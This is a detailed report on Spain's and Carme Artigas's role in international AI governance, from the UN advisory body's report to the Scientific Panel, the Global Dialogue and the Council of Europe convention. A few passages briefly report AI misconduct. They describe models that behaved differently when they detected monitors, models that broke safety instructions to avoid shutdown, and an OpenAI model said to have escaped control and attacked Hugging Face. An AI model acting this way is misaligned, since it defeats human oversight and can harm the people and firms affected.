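# Carme Artigas and Spain's AI diplomacy at the United Nations, the Council of Europe, the OECD and the AI summits

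## Carme Artigas and the UN advisory body's report, Governing AI for Humanity

Governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in several forums whose memberships overlap. All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has written a treaty on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group founded in 2020, work on principles and policy advice. The G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies, issue statements, and since November 2023 governments have also met at a series of AI summits. The agreements these forums produce differ in legal force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A General Assembly resolution is normally a recommendation, which carries the political weight of the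 states behind it but does not oblige them to act. A summit declaration is a statement of intent and is not legally binding.

### Artigas and the making of the Advisory Body

Before entering government, Carme Artigas co-founded Synergic Partners, a data-analysis company that the Spanish telecoms group Telefónica bought in 2015. In 2020 she became Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, a post just below minister, which she held until 2023. Her biography in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists the national AI strategy, the cybersecurity plan and a charter of digital rights among her duties, along with representing Spain at the OECD and the G20. According to Esteban García's *Carme Artigas* (2026), she also took part in the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act.

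In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made Carme Artigas co-chair of his High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) while she was still in the Spanish government. The other co-chair was James Manyika, a senior vice-president of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Artigas left office at the end of that year and kept the UN role, so she was a serving Spanish official for only about two of the body's twelve months.

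Artigas, like all members, served in a personal capacity under the terms of reference annexed to *Governing AI for Humanity*, so she was not Spain's delegate even for those two months. Guterres chose the members from government nominees and a public call for candidates. The UN reports more than 2,000 nominations for the 39 members, who came from 33 countries; draft slides on the report give a lower figure of at least 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Women outnumbered men by one. The members included a minister from the United Arab Emirates, the Singapore government's chief AI officer, professors from Beijing, a Franciscan friar and executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Vanina Martinez Posse, a researcher at an institute of Spain's national research council, was also a member.

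The UN advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. In its opening note, the members describe it as a "majority consensus". They affirmed "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the whole, where "unilateral" probably means "unqualified". Members did not have to endorse every point, and the text did not commit their employers. Readers therefore cannot attribute a given sentence to Artigas, Google or Spain.

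Manyika told reporters at Davos in January 2024, according to a UN transcript, that members had held some 400 meetings in just over two months to produce an interim report. He also described their disagreements. Members from the global South tended to be hopeful about AI but worried about being excluded from it. Some members wanted to start from long-term risks and others from present harms. They also disagreed about whether to choose an institution immediately, perhaps one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Marietje Schaake of Stanford University thought it would be presumptuous, after six weeks, to announce how the world should govern AI. The group settled on "form follows function". The interim report of December 2023 set out five principles and seven functions to be carried out internationally, from horizon scanning to enforcing norms, but proposed no institution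 to perform them.

The members spent the first half of 2024 on consultations. They held 18 specialist sessions with more than 500 participants, read over 250 written submissions and met in person in Geneva and Singapore, after an earlier meeting in New York. They also commissioned a survey on AI risks, which 348 experts from 68 countries answered.

Artigas explained the advisory body's report at a press briefing in Geneva three weeks before its publication. In the transcript, the UN's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), she says, "I'm not representing Spain at all." She argued that a global approach would be fairer, because countries now excluded from discussions would get a say; more effective, because governments that distrust one another could still share information and avoid undercutting each other on safety; and more efficient, because existing bodies could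 stop duplicating work. She said the recommendations would establish who should meet to settle questions about AI, rather than settle them all. When a reporter asked whether governments were on board, she answered that the body had consulted independent experts and kept states informed, while the states negotiated their own agreement, the Global Digital Compact, in parallel.

After the report's publication, Artigas returned to the theme in a newspaper article with Manyika, *Unlocking AI's potential for all*. They conceded that experts disagree fiercely about where AI is heading, but argued that this was a reason to adopt rules that can change rather than have none. The article gives more space to helping countries get the computing power, data and skills they lack than to AI's dangers.

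### The diagnosis, and a count of who takes part

The Advisory Body's central claim was that the world has a "global governance deficit" in AI. Many documents on AI already existed, and the members counted 29 from UN bodies and related organisations alone, none of them binding. But they saw three gaps. The first was representation, because many countries had no part in writing the rules. The second was coordination, because separate initiatives, including those of the UN's own agencies, did not fit together. The third was implementation, because commitments did not turn into results, partly because poorer countries lacked the means and partly because nobody held companies or governments to them.

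To measure the first of these gaps, the members counted how many of seven international initiatives from outside the UN each country had joined. The seven were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe treaty, a GPAI ministerial declaration, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

| Initiatives joined, out of seven | Number of countries |
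|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The rows add up to the UN's 193 member states, so the 118 that had joined nothing in the sample make up 61 per cent of the membership. Africa accounts for 48 of them and the Asia-Pacific group for 44. None are from the UN's Western group, which has 29 countries.

Only the seven countries in the top row appear by name: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Spain's score works out to five, because it belongs to the OECD, the Council of Europe and GPAI and signed at Bletchley and Seoul. It gets no credit for the G7 or the G20 because it belongs to neither, although it attends the G20 as a permanent guest. The European Union belongs to both, but the advisory body's members did not credit a country with an initiative merely because the Union had joined.

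The figure of 118 countries is better evidence than the figure of seven. Only seven governments belong to the G7, so with a G7 statement in the sample, the top row could never have held more than seven countries. However, the sample leaves out UN initiatives, and the General Assembly had unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024. The 118 countries had therefore taken part in some international work on AI, but they had been absent from the smaller forums, where most of the drafting was going on.

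### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body's first proposal was an international scientific panel on AI. Companies with expensive laboratories know far more about the technology than most governments do, and the panel was meant to narrow that gap. Volunteer experts from many disciplines would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports whenever a new risk appeared. The panel would mostly collate other people's research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

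Its findings would inform a policy dialogue, which would be open to every member state to address the representation gap. The dialogue would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, once to focus on opportunities and once on risks. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute in another. States could also choose to share reports of AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

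The third idea is an AI standards exchange, which deals with coordination. Several organisations write technical standards for AI, including the International Organization for Standardization and the UN's International Telecommunication Union, but they have no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". The exchange would keep a common register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify missing standards.

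Three further proposals concern the means to build and use AI. The members noted that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. They recommended a capacity development network of UN-affiliated training centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would teach public officials, provide local researchers with computing time and data, and run "sandboxes", controlled settings for testing a system before its release. *Governing AI for Humanity* compares the network to a version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spread across many countries.

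A global fund for AI would help to pay for this. Governments and companies would contribute money and resources in kind, and both would sit on its board with philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies. The members wanted poor countries to have at least shared computers for small and medium-sized models, such as one that trains farmers in their own language. They did not promise the computing power that even rich countries struggle to get. Users would book time on the shared computers and pay modest fees towards the running costs.

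The global AI data framework covers the data used to train AI models. In health care, the members wrote, about half of the leading data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. They suggested that a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law start work on common principles, ways of recording where training data came from, and model contracts for sharing it. They also favoured data trusts, in which trustees control access to pooled data on terms set by its owners. None of this needed to be binding law, and the framework would create no new rights over data.

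The last recommendation in Governing AI for Humanity was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. Each UN agency deals with one side of AI, such as labour, health or intellectual property. The office would connect their work and support the panel, the dialogue and the other proposed initiatives. Other agencies could lend it some of its staff. The members listed tasks for its first year, including quarterly reports to governments on its progress.

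The recommendations cost little apart from the fund, and none of them requires a treaty, so governments could easily adopt some and not others. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits them with inspiring the Global Digital Compact, in which states agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue.

### Why the members did not propose an agency

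Guterres's terms of reference allowed the Advisory Body to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of "a new international agency" for AI. In the UN report, the members declined to recommend one "currently", and gave political reasons before technical ones. Their consultations had not produced a convincing case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Such an agency would also need treaty obligations to enforce, and none existed. The members wanted proposals that states could put into effect within about a year.

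The members examined the usual institutional models and found each a poor fit. The IAEA polices a limited set of materials, much of it held by states, but AI has no equivalent of uranium, and companies hold much of the most powerful technology. The International Civil Aviation Organization can separate civilian from military uses, which is hard to do with a general-purpose AI model. The members viewed the Financial Action Task Force more favorably. It sets rules against money laundering without a treaty. Its members review one another, and a country that fails to comply suffers damage to its reputation.

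The refusal was conditional, since states might need an institution with real powers if risks grew "more serious, and more concentrated". The members suggested three developments that might trigger the change: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024. They recognised that AI moves quickly and that a response that waits for the threat to appear may come too late. They therefore proposed monitoring, with the scientific panel commissioning research on the question and the dialogue serving as a place to report incidents. But the panel could only warn, and the decision to start building an agency would still rest with the governments that had shown no interest in one.

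### Criticisms and replies

At the Geneva briefing, a journalist from UN Brief asked whether technology companies had too much influence on the body. A critic could point to Manyika's job at Google and to the seats held by Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Artigas rejected the suggestion, saying that academics and non-governmental organisations were well represented and that a co-chair sometimes had to referee between the camps. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a member from Senegal, added that a body meant to bring everyone together could hardly leave the companies out.

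The reply is fair on numbers, since those four companies supplied four of 39 members. The members also criticized the industry in the report, writing that nobody could justify the concentration of decisions in the technology sector. But the small number of company members does not answer the objection to Manyika as co-chair. He kept his post at Google throughout, and a co-chair has more say over an agenda than an ordinary member. He still had a conflict of interest, even though serving in a "personal capacity" meant that Google did not instruct him.

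A more common complaint was that the proposals lacked force. During the consultations, some organisations had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth", and in Geneva reporters from the Associated Press and Reuters pressed Artigas on whether anything in the report would bind anyone. She said it would not, because the body advised the Secretary-General, who could choose whether to take its ideas to member states. She described the mandate correctly, but the members themselves complain in the report that compliance with AI principles depends on goodwill, and their incident reporting would depend on it too.

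The funding proposal was also vague. In the UN report, the members estimated that AI capacity-building would need between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind, but they did not say how much of the total these would make up or name any donors. They said that the sum was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023 and that the new AI office would work out the details. The precedent they cited, the Joint SDG Fund, is discouraging. The fund, which pays for UN development work, raised $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023, a sixth of the lower estimate, and private companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017.

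### Artigas's views in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Artigas was a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center and an operating partner at the investment firm Nazca Capital, where she chairs the technology committee. On 14 September she commented on the public alarm about AI on the Catalan television programme *Cafè d'idees*. *La veritat que s'amaga darrere del pànic* (Frisach, 2026) described what made up that alarm: engineers resigning in fear of human extinction, chief executives asking to stop the machines, and an OpenAI model that had slipped out of control and attacked the company Hugging Face.

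Artigas was unimpressed by the industry's surprise. In *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, published the same day, Artigas (2026) argued that AI companies had known the risks for years and had spent those years avoiding supervision. The title uses a Spanish idiom, "to have fallen out of a cherry tree", for someone who acts naive. Her complaint is consistent with what she said in Geneva in 2024, that the governance deficit was worst in accountability because private laboratories had no duty to publish what they found. It is also a little awkward for her own report, which proposed no supervisor but named loss of control as a possible reason to create one. An AI system attacking a real company looks much like that loss of control.

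In October, at the Foro La Toja, a conference in Galicia, Artigas was asked to consider the objection that the EU cannot regulate companies whose models and infrastructure it needs. She answered that Europe also depends on its energy companies and regulates them, Esteban García reports. She wanted the EU to decide which parts of the AI supply chain to control, and mentioned energy and industrial data. The comparison with energy companies works for legal authority but is weaker for bargaining power, because an electricity company cannot take its grid out of Spain, whereas an American developer can delay or withhold a product from the European market.

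In the same interview, Artigas named the freedom to form one's own opinion as the great right that AI threatens. The worry already appeared in the 2024 report, where some members feared the effects of an AI trained on a person's own data becoming that person's main intermediary with the world. In the accompanying risk survey, experts from the UN's Western group, which includes Spain, rated damage to information integrity the most worrying of 14 possible harms, at 4.28 out of 5.

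## How Spain helped turn the report into UN institutions

On 22 September 2024, the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In it they committed to creating two of the bodies that the Advisory Body had proposed, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They also asked for a working group on data governance and for voluntary ways to finance AI training and computing in poorer countries. States had negotiated most of the compact while the Advisory Body was still writing, so the two institutions cannot have come from its final report alone. Member states had not yet decided how many scientists would sit on the Panel, who would choose them, or whether the Dialogue would lead to any agreed text.

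### Eight months of drafting

In November 2024, Philémon Yang, the President of the General Assembly, asked ambassadors Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica to lead the talks on these questions. They chaired the first meeting on 17 January 2025, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025).

As co-facilitators, Gómez and Chan called the meetings, wrote the text, chose which requests to take into the next draft and judged when the talks had gone on long enough. But they could not overrule anyone. The Assembly had to adopt the result, and because the co-facilitators wanted consensus, a single determined delegation could delay it. In this role, Gómez was also working for the Assembly rather than the Spanish government. The Spanish prime minister's office, La Moncloa, has since written that Spain "spearheaded"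 the two bodies, for example in *Spanish national Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance* (2026). This gives Spain too much credit, since Chan had an equal share in the work.

CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives the dates of the drafts in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). An elements paper of 28 February 2025 outlined the scope and functions of the two bodies. The zero draft, the first full text, followed on 19 March, and the co-facilitators revised it on 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July.

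Gómez and Chan soon had to give up their original design for the Panel. Under that design, described in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to define the research areas and oversee everything the Panel published. States, voting in the General Assembly, would have elected only an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to that work. By 4 June a single panel of 40 had replaced both committees, with the Secretary-General proposing the members and the Assembly appointing them.

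Successive drafts excluded military AI more firmly over the summer. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dated 4 June, the co-facilitators merely described the Global Digital Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain. In the third revision, the resolution itself did "not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The fourth extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, so that neither could take up the subject on its own initiative. The adopted text keeps this wording, although in the preamble rather than the operative paragraphs. Spain took up military AI at the summit it hosted in A Coruña in 2026.

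States also disagreed about what should follow the first meetings. On 4 June the plan was to include a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact. On 24 June the plan changed to a separate General Assembly resolution, which was contentious, according to CADE. In July the co-facilitators instead proposed a declaration that governments would negotiate and that companies and civil society groups could also endorse. States eventually agreed only that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue would hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities.

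The July letter from Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. The July draft evidently did not go through as it stood, since the Assembly adopted a different text without a vote more than five weeks later, on 26 August 2025. The final version dropped the declaration and restored an instruction that the co-facilitators had removed in July, to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. In *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the leadership of Gómez and Chan "key" to the consensus.

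### What the Assembly agreed

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets out the agreed rules. The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

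Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest and keep the disclosure up to date if appointed. The 4 June draft had only encouraged them to do so. But the resolution has no rule about which interests disqualify a candidate.

The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular themes if it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe what a policy would do but not tell governments to adopt it.

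The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society take part, and two ambassadors write a summary. Neither body has its own budget. The UN supports them "within existing resources", and donors may add voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly can reconsider both bodies in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

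### A contested vote and a meeting in Madrid

The consensus broke down before the Panel's members were appointed. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 candidates Guterres had recommended from more than 2,600. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded position. The American delegation called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although six months earlier it had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but feared that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. Two Americans still became members, the maximum the rules allow. Román Orús is the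 member from Spain.

During the same debate, Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez repeated the offer that month in New Delhi and called the UN "the best option" for a global framework, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez calls in New Delhi for "an inclusive global framework"* (2026). The members began work in March, and Sánchez opened their Madrid meeting in the lower house of parliament on 22 April.

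In *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain* (2026), Sánchez told the scientists that five companies, all from one country, hold almost 60 per cent of the market for generative AI. That country, he said, has 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against about 5 per cent for the EU. He called this an oligarchy rather than a market. He argued that technology does not bring social progress by itself, since it took unions, scientists and governments to turn the industrial revolution into better lives, and governments and scientists to limit nuclear power. He wanted common rules for AI under the UN, but conceded that regulation would achieve little without the backing of businesses and researchers.

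In his nuclear comparison, Sánchez wrongly said that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had expired. That treaty has no end date; the one that lapsed in February 2026 was New START, between the United States and Russia. The comparison also sets a standard that the new bodies cannot meet. The IAEA has inspectors who visit nuclear sites under binding agreements, and it can report a country to the Security Council, whereas the Panel has no inspectors and no right to see inside a laboratory.

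Sánchez ended by citing a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, in which AI models referred to the humans monitoring them as "watchers" and behaved differently when they detected that someone was observing. "We are not going to be 'watchers'," he told the Panel. However, the Assembly had asked the Panel's members to do something close to watching, and any action on their findings would have to come from governments such as his.

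### The lab in Valencia

Spain also provided money and a location. In 2025 it pledged a voluntary contribution of three million euros, which La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026) links to the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue. Press coverage and speeches tend to link the money to the AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia, but neither the government's announcements nor the UN's press release gives a separate figure for the lab. The Panel's four donors are Spain, Germany, Japan and the Omidyar Network Fund.

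The lab opened on 28 May 2026 at an existing UN technology centre in Quart de Poblet, just outside Valencia. It reports to ODET, the UN's digital office. Its head is Ana García Robles, a Spanish telecommunications engineer who spent nearly a decade as secretary general of the Big Data Value Association, a European partnership of companies and public bodies.

Spanish officials have described the lab in grand terms. The government's delegate in the region predicts that Valencia will be the "global epicentre" of the debate, according to *Coordination meeting with the head of the UN's AI Governance Laboratory* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. Sánchez told the Panel that governments and companies would jointly define standards for trustworthy AI there.

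UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026) gives a more modest account. The lab's staff build networks, compare countries' AI policies and try out new forms of cooperation, but they do not set standards.

The launch included four workshops on how to make different countries' AI rules work together and how companies put such rules into practice. For the Geneva Dialogue, ODET planned a white paper on the first subject, with policy options for governments, and a report on industry practice for the second. It said in advance that both would express the contributing experts' views, not necessarily the UN's.

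### The preliminary report and the Geneva Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members adopted the Advisory Body's disclaimer, including its odd wording.

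Their central finding is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. They cite research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. They also report that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have firm evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act.

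The Advisory Body decided not to propose an agency, but gave loss of control as one reason to reconsider. The Panel has now reported early signs of loss of control, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend an agency in response. The report also broadly confirms Sánchez's figures, putting the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75 per cent. It adds that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, which applies to Spain too.

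Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Spanish government put attendance at 4,200, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Many of the 118 countries that had joined none of the earlier initiatives must therefore have attended. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of emerging agreement. One, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop AI and benefit from it.

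Spain's own proposal was an international coalition to protect children from harms such as manipulation and sexual deepfakes. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, presented it with the support of France, Kenya and the EU. The aim is for members to agree on common principles under UN auspices, according to La Moncloa's *Spain spearheads an international coalition to protect children* (2026). In the week of the proposal, UN News (2026) listed seventeen member countries, including Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Japan and the home countries of both co-chairs. Neither the United States nor China, whose companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, had joined.

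López and Roberto Viola, a senior official of the European Commission, both spoke for Spain in Geneva. Viola read a statement on behalf of the European Union and all its member states, published as the EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Spain shared the general position in that statement with the 26 other members, but the children's coalition was a Spanish initiative with EU backing.

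### What became of the seven recommendations

| The Advisory Body's proposal | What states agreed in resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted, with one report a year and optional briefs but no quarterly digest |
| Policy dialogue | Adopted in a weaker form, with one meeting a year instead of two and no arrangement for sharing incident reports |
| AI standards exchange | Left out; the compatibility of countries' approaches is a topic for the Dialogue |
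| Capacity development network | Left out; UN agencies receive encouragement to help with training and computing |
| Global fund for AI | Left out; donors may support the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Global AI data framework | Left out; open data is a topic for the Dialogue |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | No new office; existing UN staff support both bodies |

ODET does some of what the Advisory Body wanted an AI office to do, since it coordinates the Panel's secretariat and runs the Valencia lab. But it covers digital technology in general.

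The network and the fund, the two proposals that needed substantial funding, are the ones poorer countries are most likely to miss. They may still return in some form. At the launch of the preliminary report, recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres promised to set out proposals "soon" to help countries build capacity, but carrying them out still depends on donors committing money.

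### Complaints about inclusion and impact

The negotiators promised an inclusive process but mostly met behind closed doors. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, writes that they invited civil society, academics and companies only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. This criticism applies partly to Gómez and Chan, who ran the meetings, though governments often insist on negotiating alone. Such limited access is also hard to reconcile with the Global Digital Compact, in which states had promised "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in AI governance. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, quoted that promise in a published letter to the Dialogue's co-chairs.

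The co-chairs replied in Geneva that their process had been open and participatory, and IT-Online describes six months of consultations beginning in January 2026. This addresses the complaint about the Dialogue, but not about the earlier negotiation that set its rules. García Robles, the head of the Valencia lab, has made the related criticism that countries of the global South may be formally included without being able to influence the discussion.

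Rahimi-Midani also worried that governments would choose the scientists for political reasons, and noted that Iran wanted selection to stay "firmly under the authority of Member States". The worry has some basis in the resolution, since the Assembly appoints the members and governments' nominees get due consideration. But the Secretary-General draws up the list, and members promise not to take instructions from any government. The preliminary report is blunt, which is some evidence that they have kept that promise.

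The complaint about impact is harder to answer. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. The Dialogue has produced a summary and a date for its next meeting, May 2027 in New York. Its defenders can fairly reply that it is new and that a shared assessment has to come before shared rules. But states removed even the planned declaration from the resolution, so they have not committed to writing any rules.

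### A change of government in Madrid

The conservative People's Party won Spain's snap general election on 29 November 2026. It and the far-right party Vox together have 186 of the 350 seats in the lower house, ten more than a majority requires, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-What happens now after Spain's general election?* (2026). Sánchez remains acting prime minister, with limited powers.

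On 6 December the PP and Vox were still negotiating. They hoped to agree on a programme before the new parliament was due to meet on 23 December, but had not yet discussed how to divide posts (García Crespo, 2026, *El PP y Vox esperan cerrar un acuerdo programático*). Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the leader of the conservative PP, favoured a coalition and thought it would be "very difficult" to hold a vote to install him before 6 January (La Voz de Galicia, 2026, *Feijoo apuesta por un Gobierno de coalición con Vox*).

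The Straits Times' guide to the next steps covers cabinet posts and welfare policy but not AI, so the effect on Spain's UN commitments can only be inferred. The Panel and the Dialogue do not depend on who governs in Madrid, because the General Assembly created them and the scientists' terms run until February 2029. Further Spanish money does depend on the government, as does the children's coalition, which López launched less than five months before the election without a treaty or UN resolution behind it.

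## Spain in the Council of Europe treaty, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

Spain joined in adopting resolution 79/325 in its own name, but it is not an individual party to the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Union signed and ratified the treaty, but none of its 27 member states did so individually. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, although every EU country belongs to it.

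### What the Framework Convention requires

Parties to the convention undertake to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each chooses its own laws to do this. The Council of Europe's *Convenio Marco del Consejo de Europa sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Derechos Humanos* sets out the principles they accept, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights are significantly affected by an AI system must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. Governments must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

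Article 16 contains the most concrete duties. Governments must adopt measures to identify, monitor and document risks throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, to require testing before its first use. They must consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they find incompatible with human rights, but the convention does not ban any uses.

Each party must have at least one independent body to supervise compliance, and must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. At the Conference, members discuss problems, recommend interpretations and consider amendments. The convention has no court of its own, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

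### Private companies and national security

Negotiators disagreed about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted it to cover the public and private sectors by default, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*. The American negotiators wanted companies covered only if their own government opted in.

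The compromise is in Article 3(1)(b). The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

This is stronger than the American proposal, because no party may ignore private companies altogether. But the second option requires only that a party conform with the treaty's purpose and its own existing human rights obligations. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

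The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only three declarations. Norway and the EU chose to apply the convention's obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The United States has signed without declaring a choice and would have to make one if it ratified.

The convention does not cover national defence at all. Parties "are not obliged" to apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

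### Why Spain is not a signatory

The reason is a rule of EU law called exclusive external competence, under which only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect the EU's common rules or change their scope. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), ministers from the member states found that the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act and other EU law that this rule applies, and concluded that "only the Union should become a party". They had used the same reasoning in August 2024 to authorise the signature.

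Portugal and Italy were not convinced. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), Portugal argued that the Union and its member states shared competence, particularly over matters outside the AI Act. It pointed out that the convention's national security exemption is incomplete because states must still respect human rights law. Italy made a similar case in the Council of the European Union's *Fin del procedimiento escrito* (2025), adding that the AI Act needs national legislation to work fully.

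Portugal's reading of the exemption is closer to the treaty than the Council's, which simply calls national security "excluded". The ministers dealt with the objection by telling the Commission not to discuss national security at the Conference of the Parties. They added that the division of powers should be reassessed for any future agreement, so the decision does not automatically keep Spain out of another AI treaty.

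Under the decision, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Agreements the EU concludes also bind its member states, so Spain will have obligations under the convention without being a party to it. In practice, Spanish companies will mostly deal with the AI Act, which already applies to them.

This explains a discrepancy in some online trackers. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* lists Spain and the other 26 EU members among the convention's "implementers", but its timeline names only the Union and the non-EU states that signed. The label is defensible if it means the convention will have effects in Spain, but readers could easily mistake the implementers for signatories.

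### One ratification out of five

The EU ratified the convention in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. Once the convention has the required ratifications, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the October count still holds, four more ratifications in December 2026 would bring it into force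 only on 1 April 2027.

Fifteen of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed the treaty. Spain's lack of a signature does not indicate opposition, because the rule that prevented it from signing also applied to France and Germany.

### The argument over 27 votes

The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If all 21 signatories ratified and the others had one vote each, a single vote would give the EU the same weight as San Marino, while 27 would let it outvote the other 20 combined.

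The EU has no automatic right to cast its member states' votes. A December 2023 draft would have let it do so, according to *El Convenio sobre inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos, democracia y Estado de derecho* (Cotino Hueso, 2023), but the final text has no such clause. The parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so any of them could refuse an EU request to cast those votes.

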